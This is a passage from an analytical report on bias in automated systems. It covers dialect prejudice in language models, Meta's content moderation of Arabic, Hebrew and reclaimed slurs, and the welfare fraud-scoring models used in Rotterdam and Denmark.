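Yang found that dialect also affects how well models reason. On maths, logic and planning problems, small open models lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy when the wording was in African American English, and at most 1.2 points when it contained random errors or was a translation. GPT-5.5 also did worse in the dialect. These results show that recent models still handle the dialect differently from other changes in wording and give its speakers worse answers, although a lower score on a maths problem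 is not a judgement of anyone's character.

### From tweets to hiring and grading

The trials do not predict what a model would do in a courtroom. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, and the models had no other evidence, so dialect was the only thing that could affect the verdict. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial, and they oppose using models to judge defendants. They are more worried about hiring, where some employers already use software to analyze applicants' social media posts.

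Evidence from more realistic hiring tests is mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of how models screen résumés, cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the job produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. This is the opposite of what the adjectives in the trait tests would suggest. However, the experiment signalled race mainly through applicants' names, which is closer to naming a group than to writing in its dialect. The result is a good reason not to infer hiring decisions from adjectives, but it doesn't show that writing in a dialect does applicants no harm.

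Style can affect a model's judgment even when the model has interview answers to assess. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) simulated job interviews of ten questions each, with a scoring guide, and compared confident answers with hedged ones. The models rated the hedging candidates lower and were less likely to advance them. This format is much closer to real screening than a single tweet is, although hedging is not a dialect and some employers do want confidence. Running the same test with answers in two dialects would show whether dialect prejudice persists when the model has relevant evidence.

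The evidence on grading is thinner. In a demonstration for *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored a child's essay higher when the prompt attributed it to a "White" student than when it named a "Black" one. This bias is overt, and the evidence for it is a single essay. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites a study in which bias in GPT-4's essay scores did not vary significantly with students' gender or first language. But *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which scoring models picked up clues to students' backgrounds from writing style alone, so removing names from essays would not make the grading blind.

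Grading differs from the trials because a teacher may legitimately be testing command of standard English. Giving a lower mark for "she be drinking" in a formal essay can correctly apply the rules of the exercise, even if one thinks the rules unfair. But if a student uses the same phrase while explaining a correct maths answer, a lower mark would penalise the student for the dialect.

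## Moderating Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

Software that removes posts from social networks must also handle dialects, and its mistakes take effect immediately. The best-documented case concerns Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, during the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into clashes with police, then into Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing.

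The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, carried out the study by interviewing Meta employees and affected users, examining internal data and reviewing individual cases. BSR published the study as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

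BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to describe events as they happened. It found that, in both languages, Meta removed posts that broke no rule and left up posts that did. Wrongful removals were more common per user in Arabic, and missed violations seemed more common in Hebrew.

### A classifier for one language

A classifier is a program that sorts posts into types, such as those that probably break a rule. In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so its software looked for hostile posts in Arabic without waiting for anyone to complain. Meta detected potential violations at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributes this largely to the difference in classifiers and to American terrorism law.

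Because Meta had no Hebrew classifier, Hebrew speakers avoided the mistakes one would have made, but more incitement in Hebrew stayed online, where it could harm both Palestinians and Israelis. Human reviewers could not make up for the lack of a classifier, because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting and the number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days.

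BSR thought that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, both because the dialect is less common and because the classifiers were trained on human reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer from another country misreads a Palestinian idiom as a threat, the classifier learns to label it as one. BSR also suspected that Meta had often failed to send posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.

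| | Arabic | Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile speech classifier | Yes | No |
| Human reviewers | Some may not have known the Palestinian dialect | Fluent and familiar with Israel, but too few |
| Error that seemed more common than in the other language | Wrongful removal | Missed violation |

BSR listed both dialect problems as possible causes for Meta to investigate, but had not measured their effects. The number of wrongful removals per user also differs from a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the fighting, or if Meta checked more of their posts, they would have more posts wrongly removed even if each harmless post ran the same risk. The size of the difference is unknown because BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language and considered Meta's internal figures too weak to publish.

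### How one removal shrinks an audience

When Meta removed a post, it usually also gave the user a strike. Strikes could mean that other people had to type an account's exact name to find it, or that its posts appeared lower in their feeds. Meta told users about the first penalty but not the second, so someone could lose much of their audience without knowing it.

Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed and won. Users who did not appeal kept what BSR calls "false" strikes after the fighting had ended. BSR considered this a key problem, especially for journalists and activists, who needed an audience most during the crisis.

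Some complaints about lost reach had causes other than false strikes. Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine, to lower the risk that online anger would lead to violence. Instagram also had a worldwide fault on 5 and 6 May that blocked stories containing reshared posts. Users whose audience suddenly shrank had no way to tell which of these was the cause.

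### How the al-Aqsa hashtag vanished from search

On 7 May, Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, during prayers. Many people used the hashtag #AlAqsa in posts about the mosque. At some point, an outsourced Meta worker updating the list of hashtags that the company hides from search took terms from a new US Treasury list. That list included the "Al Aqsa Brigade", an armed group named after the mosque.

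The worker added #AlAqsa to Meta's list, and the software hid the hashtag from search results. The posts stayed up, but people looking for news of the mosque could not find them by searching for the hashtag. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published the reason the next day.

The error was in the blocklist entry, which shortened the name of an armed group to the name of a mosque. The software applied the list as written, and no classifier misjudged a post in this case. Anybody familiar with Jerusalem would probably have noticed the mistake, but Meta didn't require a second person to approve the entry. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve additions from contractors and that the company check the quality of its blocklists.

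### American terrorism lists and Palestinian politics

US law also shaped Meta's written rules. American companies may not give "material support" to organisations that the US Secretary of State has designated as foreign terrorists. Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations banned such groups from its platforms and also prohibited other users from praising them.

Hamas is on the American list, and in 2021 it governed Gaza. The policy made no exception for praising a designated group's work as a government. If a Gaza resident thanked the local authorities for reopening a clinic, the post could count as praise for Hamas and break the rule, while an Israeli could post the same thanks to the Israeli health ministry without that risk. The penalty was heavy because Meta treated violations of this policy as more severe than hate speech or incitement to violence.

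BSR points out that terrorism lists around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Civil society organisations told BSR of violent Israeli extremist groups that Meta had left off its own list. BSR warns that leaving out known groups may be discriminatory, though it does not think the two sides need equal numbers of entries.

How much of this the law requires is disputed. A company that lets Hamas run an account faces an obvious legal risk, but it is much less clear that a private user's praise of Hamas makes the company a supporter of terrorism. BSR attributes the effect on Palestinians partly to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. It advised Meta to explain that interpretation publicly, consider dropping the ban on praise from the policy, and fund research into what "material support" means on a social network.

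### Why BSR called the bias unintentional

The Oversight Board had asked about bias without defining it. BSR called bias intentional if someone deliberately treats people differently, and unintentional if neutral-looking rules or legal requirements affect some people differently. It found no sign of hostility towards any nationality or religion in the teams responsible, and no evidence that Meta had set out to benefit or harm a group. But it found several cases of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, including in the terrorism policy and the unequal moderation systems.

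This conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence Meta supplied. BSR used internal documents and interviews with employees, who would be unlikely to admit to prejudice, and it states that its work is not an audit. Still, the causes it identified would have produced much of the harm without any prejudice. But once the report was published, Meta knew how its systems affected Palestinians, so later effects are harder to describe as unforeseen.

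### The lower threshold of October 2023

Meta lowered its thresholds for hiding comments after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Meta normally hid a comment when its software was at least 80% certain that the comment was hostile. The company reduced this to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

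The Oversight Board confirmed the general change in December 2023, when it ruled on Meta's removal of a video from al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta told the board that it had temporarily lowered the thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The percentages and the separate setting for the Palestinian territories come from the newspaper.

If the software's certainty that a comment is hostile is accurate, 20 out of 100 comments that score 80% are harmless, compared with 75 out of 100 that score 25%. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% therefore hides additional comments whose chance of being harmless ranges from 20% to 75%. The share of harmless comments among everything Meta hides is below 75%, because the total includes comments with much higher scores.

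A company may reasonably accept more false positives during a war, because a missed threat could get somebody killed and hiding a comment does less harm than deleting an account. But this defence assumes that the scores are accurate. BSR had warned a year earlier that the Arabic classifiers were probably worse at Palestinian Arabic, so a score of 25% may have been less reliable for Palestinians than for anyone else. People at Meta also chose the thresholds by territory, so the unequal treatment was deliberate even if their motive was safety.

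### The meanings of "shaheed"

Meta can ask the Oversight Board for guidance on its rules through policy advisory opinions, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. One of these, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (March 2024), concerns an Arabic word that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". Meta had removed posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous people "shaheed", because it treated the word as praise.

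The board objected that "shaheed" has several meanings. Some people use it to honour men who died while killing others. But Arabic speakers also use it for people who died in accidents or were killed by soldiers in a bombardment, and journalists may use it in a report without endorsing anyone. It is also a personal name, and other languages have borrowed it. The board thought it probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

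The board recommended that Meta stop treating the word alone as a violation. It said Meta should still remove posts that use the word if they break another rule or contain a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to a designated attack. Meta accepted this approach later in 2024.

The mistake was in the rule, so better software would not have solved the problem. A classifier that caught every post calling a listed person a shaheed would have enforced the wrong translation more thoroughly. The new approach also has a drawback: a post that glorifies a killer in subtle terms and shows no weapon is now more likely to stay up.

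### The same mechanism in English

English-language classifiers can also learn reviewers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), an early demonstration, examined widely used collections of tweets that people had marked as offensive or harmless. Tweets with features of African American English were more often marked offensive, and classifiers trained on the collections learned the association. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or came from a self-identified African American.

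That difference alone doesn't prove the marks were wrong, because the tweets also differed in content. But when Sap and colleagues told people that a tweet was probably in African American English, they were significantly less likely to mark it as offensive. Some of the original marks must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the dialect. BSR suspected a similar problem among reviewers who read Palestinian Arabic. The classifiers here had a single task, unlike the chatbots that attached stereotypes to speakers of the same dialect.

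Slurs are a harder test because members of a community sometimes reclaim an insult and use it among themselves with pride or affection, though it remains an insult from an outsider. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well current kinds of moderation system can distinguish the two uses. Their November 2026 audit used 300 English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each text, and in about 59% of the texts a majority considered the use reclaimed.

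The researchers tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation, including Meta's LlamaGuard 3. They added Perspective, an older and widely used classifier that its makers are retiring. To measure agreement with the community they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

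A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the system does no better than chance. A system that called every use reclaimed would be right 59% of the time and still have a kappa of 0. The systems' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every score was negative and the highest was 0.04.

Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and was right only 37% of the time overall. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so it was partly the wrong tool for this task, although platforms increasingly reuse such tools for new purposes. LlamaGuard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word, even though affectionate uses don't fit its definition of hate, which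 covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between platforms' written rules and how AI enforces them.

Chance and Chang then gave the systems that accept instructions a second prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With the definitions, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 agreed more often with the community, while Llama 3 and another small model did worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, estimates the probability that a text breaks a policy. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, its estimates fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the model may have distinguished the two slightly, although Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform and no help in distinguishing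 them.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Chance and Chang's community members judged each text assuming that its author belonged to the group, but only the second prompt mentioned this assumption to the models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that information, with the definitions adding little. Real moderators often lack it too, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of judging a text without knowing its author as much as the models' weaknesses.

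The audit has other limits. Nearly half of the texts came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, so those texts are harder to classify than ordinary posts. The general-purpose models it tested are also well behind those that companies use now. The scores are better evidence that these systems struggled with reclaimed language than of how often a platform removes it today.

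Products that do the same job gave such different results that whether a post stays up can depend on which one the platform buys. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* raises the related concern that most platforms adapt a model another company built, so a choice made in training that model affects what people can post on many platforms at once.

### Language models take over the reviewing

Meta is now replacing many of the human reviewers and older classifiers that BSR examined. Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

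*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta aimed for at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. The published figures don't yet show that machines do most of the reviewing, although Meta is clearly moving toward that.

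The change could help speakers of Arabic. A model trained on a lot of text about the Middle East can probably recognize al-Aqsa as a mosque, and it can take the whole sentence into account, while a blocklist only matches a name. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and interpret regional slang and code words better. But a system that covers a language may not be accurate in all its dialects. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) concludes that detectors still perform unevenly across dialects and scripts, and that language models apply local norms inconsistently.

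Meta trains its new moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If those reviewers misread Palestinian posts, the models could learn the same mistakes that BSR feared the Arabic classifiers had learned.

In November 2026, Meta employees described "skeleton teams" of moderators to Aisha Down of The Guardian, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that break no rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds their complaint that users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed.

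These are the impressions of a few anonymous people, some of whom may have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and the available counts can't confirm or refute them. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that a monitoring group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The figures don't separate languages, and the rise doesn't measure errors, because a group receives more reports as it becomes better known.

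In Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, supporters of President Lula da Silva complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which calls his opponent a future prisoner, into "Flávio future president!!". The campaign also accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone, and the opponent's campaign said that it had been treated unfairly too. Translation is a separate system from moderation, but a moderator who relied on that translation would have mistaken an insult for support. Wallace reports that Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, but ordinary users have no such promise.

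### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta told the employees that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" and found 10% more real violations. It added that users can appeal and that everyone is subject to the same rules.

The company does not appear to have published this average by language. Its two announcements from March list results by type of violation. For example, the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by over 80%. Neither announcement gives a result for Arabic, Hebrew or any other language.

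Mistakes can fall overall while rising for some users. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely used languages and 200 in all the others. A model that makes 608 mistakes in the widely used languages and 262 in the others makes 870 in total, or 13% fewer. Mistakes have fallen by 24% for most users but risen by 31% for the rest. Nothing suggests that Meta's results look like this, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

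Meta says it judges the models' decisions by comparing them with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers don't know Palestinian Arabic, a model is marked correct when it misreads a post as they do and wrong when it understands the post. Outperforming human reviewers also shows little in languages where Meta's reviewers did badly. Meta would have to test its systems on posts that Palestinians had judged, and publish wrongful removals separately from missed violations, to learn how the systems treat Palestinians.

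### The Oversight Board's inquiry

In March 2026, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's approach in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. These include fewer wrongful removals, better service in languages with little online text, and less traumatic work for human reviewers. The co-chairs urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". They also misquoted Meta as claiming to cover 98% of the languages that people use online. Meta had claimed to cover the languages spoken by 98% of people, which is much easier because a small number of languages have most of the speakers.

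On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry, announcing it in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit the results. It also requested research on languages with little online text. The board plans to write guidance for the whole industry, drawing partly on early access to Meta's new system.

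Some of the responses concern the opposite error, in which hateful posts escape detection. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, told the board that this often happens because the posts use coded language. One video celebrated the murder of six million Jews and represented them with a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A system that reacts only to offensive words would miss that video and might still remove a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. Organisations that monitor antisemitism had also recorded posts that Meta missed in May 2021, although BSR could not verify their data. Meta had no figures on whether such posts had increased, because it didn't record which group a hateful post attacked.

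Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better judgement of what a post means in its own language, and therefore tests in that language. The board's access to Meta's system is confidential, so the board may learn how the models perform in Palestinian Arabic but not be allowed to publish the figures.

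## Fraud scores for welfare claimants in Rotterdam and Denmark

Some welfare offices have used software to score how likely each claimant is to be breaking the benefit rules. The best-documented case is Rotterdam, in the Netherlands. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for access to such systems, and only Rotterdam supplied both the finished model and the code that built it.

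The city also released the model's training records by accident. It had refused to release them on privacy grounds and sent charts of them instead, but the file behind the charts contained the records, without names or phone numbers. The reporters could therefore run the city's model on real claimants' records.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with the model, which it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture, and referred those in the top 10% for investigation. Investigators typically looked into 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, fewer than the roughly 3,000 in the top 10%. Some people only had to send in bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led the city to cut or stop some people's benefits, or to demand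 large repayments.

### Five hundred decision trees

The model used 315 inputs for each claimant, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships, appointments with the welfare office and caseworkers' own assessments, some of them about physical appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, such as which languages a person spoke, how good their Dutch was and whether they had met the Dutch language requirement. Claimants in the Netherlands must reach a certain level of Dutch or risk losing some or all of their benefits. Those with eight years of schooling in Dutch meet the requirement automatically.

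The program derived its rules from past cases. No official wrote a rule that poor Dutch is suspicious, whereas police in Xinjiang wrote lists of suspicious behaviour. The program's rules took the form of decision trees, each of which is a series of questions about a person's record. The first question might be whether the person has passed the language requirement. For people who have, the next question might be their age, while the rest get a different question. Each tree in the Rotterdam model had up to nine questions, and every path through it ended in a number.

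The model combined 500 of these trees using a method called gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects for mistakes the earlier ones made. The program added up a person's 500 numbers, one from each tree, and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

Because each question depends on the answers before it, a trait can raise one person's score a lot and barely change another's. No caseworker could explain such a score to a claimant both briefly and accurately.

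### What the model learned from past investigations

The city trained the model on records of roughly 13,000 people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. About half of these people were labelled "fraud", although investigators found a breach in only about 21% of claimants picked at random.

The records differed from the general population because of how the city had chosen people to investigate. It picked some at random and others after anonymous tips, and it also ran themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. These methods find breaches at different rates, and that difference can appear in the model's scores as a difference between people.

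Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 breaches. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours and finds 500, because half of the tips are right. Every label in the city's records is correct, yet a program trained on them will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men.

The distortion arises when the investigated members of a group are not typical of it, or when investigators search some homes more thoroughly than others. Checking one group more often would not cause it by itself, since the records also include the people whom investigators cleared. Lighthouse Reports could not find out which groups the distortion had affected in Rotterdam. But the city retrained the model every year on data that included people whom earlier versions had selected, so a mistaken suspicion could influence later versions.

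The records also included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set of that size. Age nevertheless had the largest effect on the score, nearly three times that of the next input, and younger people scored higher.

### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters tested the model against two definitions of equal treatment. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

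P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

P(flagged | group A) is the probability that the model flags a member of group A. Controlled statistical parity compares only people who are alike in every other respect, which the formula represents as C:

P(flagged | group A, C = c) = P(flagged | group B, C = c)

For the simple version, the reporters scored the real records and compared groups, such as men and women. For the controlled version, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any change in a person's score came from gender. They repeated this for all the inputs and counted a person as flagged if the score was high enough for the top 10% of the original records.

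The two tests can give very different results. Parents appeared in the flagged group 1.7 times as often as their share of the records predicts, but when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other things parents have in common, such as a past relationship. For gender, the second test showed the larger effect. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so women's other traits had offset part of the effect.

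Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and the model might score them oddly. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

Neither test can show that a difference is unfair. If one group breaks the rules more often, even a perfect model will flag a larger share of its members. A model can also pass the controlled test for language and still disadvantage people who speak little Dutch, by relying on their neighbourhood instead.

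### The penalty for weak Dutch

When the reporters set the language inputs together to show poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when the inputs showed good Dutch for everyone. The table shows this result alongside those for single inputs.

| Comparison | Records | Likelihood of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor Dutch, compared with good Dutch | All proficiency inputs changed | 2.22 times |
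| Language requirement not passed, compared with passed | Unchanged | Almost 2 times |
| Language requirement not passed, compared with passed 720 days ago | Only this input changed | More than 1.5 times |
| Speaks a language besides Dutch, compared with all claimants | Unchanged | 1.4 times |

The model flagged Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, less often than expected from their numbers, so it did not penalise every foreign language. The city's records had codes for 265 languages, but many people had the code 0, and officials admitted that they didn't know what it meant. The model flagged people with that code more often than average, so having it could make a home visit from an investigator more likely.

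Caseworkers' notes had a similar effect. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the "attitude" of people with weak Dutch, perhaps because the conversations were shorter. One of the profiles the reporters tested was of an Arabic-speaking man who shared a home in a mostly migrant district, and the missing comment raised his score slightly.

When the reporters changed everyone's record to match that profile, the model flagged over 15% of claimants. It flagged more than 26% when they gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, over five times the rate for a single Dutch man. The reporters had built these profiles from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the results show how quickly disadvantages add up in the model but probably exaggerate the difference between a typical migrant and a typical Dutch claimant.

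Dutch skills are an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin, since Americans in Rotterdam may not speak Dutch either. But Western migrants make up only 9% of recipients of this kind of benefit nationally, compared with 51% for people with a non-Western migration background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

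### Accuracy and the city's reply

Despite its many inputs, the model predicted poorly. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find breaches in 21% of cases, checks on people the model selected would find them in about 32%, so roughly two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is slightly overstated, because a 50% improvement would save investigators some work, but the gain is small compared with the harm to the people wrongly selected.

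The reporters showed that the model flagged people with weak Dutch more often, but they could not check whether investigators then found more breaches among them. Rotterdam withheld the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the city knows whether the model was less accurate for some groups than for others.

The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but officials confirmed that they had not used it. The script did not check for bias by language, although Rotterdam's Court of Audit had named fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to unwanted discrimination.

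Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before Lighthouse Reports obtained it. The city says its own tests had found bias, and that it changed the selection of inputs four times but could not remove the bias. In its reply to the reporters, the city accepted their overall findings. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. It said it was working on a more transparent replacement but would not give details.

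The abstract of *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) gives 2023 as the year Rotterdam abandoned the model, after the press investigation, but the chapter's table gives 2021. If 2021 is correct, the city acted on its own tests and on criticism within the Netherlands rather than in response to the press investigation.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have seen the bias before launching the model by reading its list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare. That history includes publicly funded research from the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and reliance on benefits. Decades later, the model's inputs included motherhood, household composition and past partners. Officials who read the list would have known what questions to ask but not the answers, since few people would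 have guessed that the model would rate Turkish speakers as low-risk.

The chapter also lists seven other Dutch government systems with similar problems. One looked for fraud in student grants. A group of lawyers represented 397 accused students, 97% of whom had a migration background, though this figure may not hold for all the students accused.

### "Really Single" and the normal Danish household

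The Rotterdam model compared claimants with people who had broken the rules before, while one of Denmark's models flags people whose lives are unusual. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays most Danish benefits, combines public registers of addresses, housing, family ties, income and tax. It runs fraud models on the combined data to produce a list of cases for its staff and the municipalities to investigate. In 2019 it had up to 60 models for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (November 2024) draws on partly redacted documents about four of them and on interviews with officials and claimants.

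Single parents and single pensioners in Denmark can receive extra payments, so a claimant who secretly lives with a partner gets too much. The "Really Single" model is designed to identify these claimants. Its known inputs include income, marital status, past partners, length of stay in an area, and the home's size and number of rooms. Inputs about housing and residence seem to strongly affect the model's output.

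The model uses a method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits claimants into smaller groups according to these inputs. It rates a person as more unusual if fewer splits are needed to separate them from everyone else. Someone who resembles thousands of others stays grouped with some of them through many splits.

This method needs no examples of past fraud, so biased investigations can't distort it as they could in Rotterdam. But it measures only how rare a person's circumstances are, and rarity depends on how the majority lives. A 2022 study that Amnesty cites compared how many elderly people in Denmark share a home with their children and grandchildren:

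| Group | Share living in extended families |
| --- | --- |
| Danish majority | 3% |
| Arab | 14% |
| From Turkey | 22% |
| From Pakistan | 41% |

Three-generation households are common among elderly Pakistanis in Denmark but rare in the population as a whole. The model treats the usual Danish household as normal, even though nobody decided that other families are suspicious.

UDK's guidelines define a cohabiting partner as someone the claimant could legally marry. A widow who lives with her son and grandchildren is single by that definition and fully entitled to the supplement, but the model could still classify her as unusual because her home is crowded.

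Officials told Amnesty that they would open a case if, for example, 20 adults had registered at a two-room flat. Most people would agree that such a case is worth checking, but the documents do not show how much less crowded a home can be and still be flagged. Amnesty had no figures on how often the model flags multigenerational families. Its argument that they are at risk rests on the model's design, which is weaker evidence than the effects measured in Rotterdam.

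One of its interviews shows how narrow an official idea of marriage can be. A man whose wife of 46 years had moved to a nursing home because of her disability received a letter from the municipality suggesting that they should count as separated. However, nothing in his account indicates that an algorithm had selected him.

According to UDK's figures for 2023, 54% of the "Really Single" cases its control unit opened turned out to be legitimate. Amnesty responds that UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur, but no method of selecting cases could achieve that. The model is useful if random checks would find wrong payments in far fewer than 46% of cases. But the overall figure doesn't show whether the people wrongly investigated came evenly from all groups or mostly from migrant families.

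### "Model Abroad" and ties to other countries

Some Danish benefits depend on living in Denmark, and UDK worries that people move away without reporting it. It can check this fairly easily within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where Denmark has agreements with the other governments. For other countries it uses "Model Abroad", which estimates the strength of a person's ties to each country. The known inputs include citizenship, travel in and out, income, property and bank accounts.

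According to the documents, staff first filter for people whose ties to a country outside the area are medium or strong compared with those of other claimants, then select the ones with the most unusual living conditions. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination by nationality, because citizenship is one of the inputs and only ties outside the area count.

UDK replied that citizenship has a low weight and can produce at most a weak tie by itself. It also said that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad, and that the model selects a person only if their ties to Denmark are weak or absent. If this description is accurate, a Moroccan citizen with a job and a family in Copenhagen should not appear on the list. But citizenship could still decide which of two pensioners who travel equally often is selected, and a Dane with a house in Spain would escape this particular check.

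Amnesty also argues that foreign ties "do not evidently correlate to fraud". This is hard to reconcile with the documents, which describe how UDK tested the model on past cases and, based on the results, decided to focus on people with stronger foreign ties. Someone with a home and relatives in another country is also plausibly more likely to move there. But the tests only weakly support the model because, as in Rotterdam, past cases depend on whom officials chose to investigate.

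Amnesty suggests using tax residence instead, which is simpler and less intrusive. This would help identify people who had registered their move, but someone who hides a move from UDK may well hide it from the tax office too.

### What UDK says and what it has not released

UDK rejected the finding that discrimination is part of its models' design. It says no algorithm makes a decision against a citizen, because a caseworker reviews every case. That review is an important safeguard for people's payments, but they still face an investigation, which can involve questions about how often they eat with a friend or how much water they use.

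UDK also refused a joint audit. *How We Did It*, written by Amnesty's researchers for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that UDK said the data was too sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. It may be reasonable to keep the models' inputs secret from fraudsters, but Amnesty had also asked for results by demographic group, which would be of little use to them. UDK answered that it did not hold the demographic data and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases.

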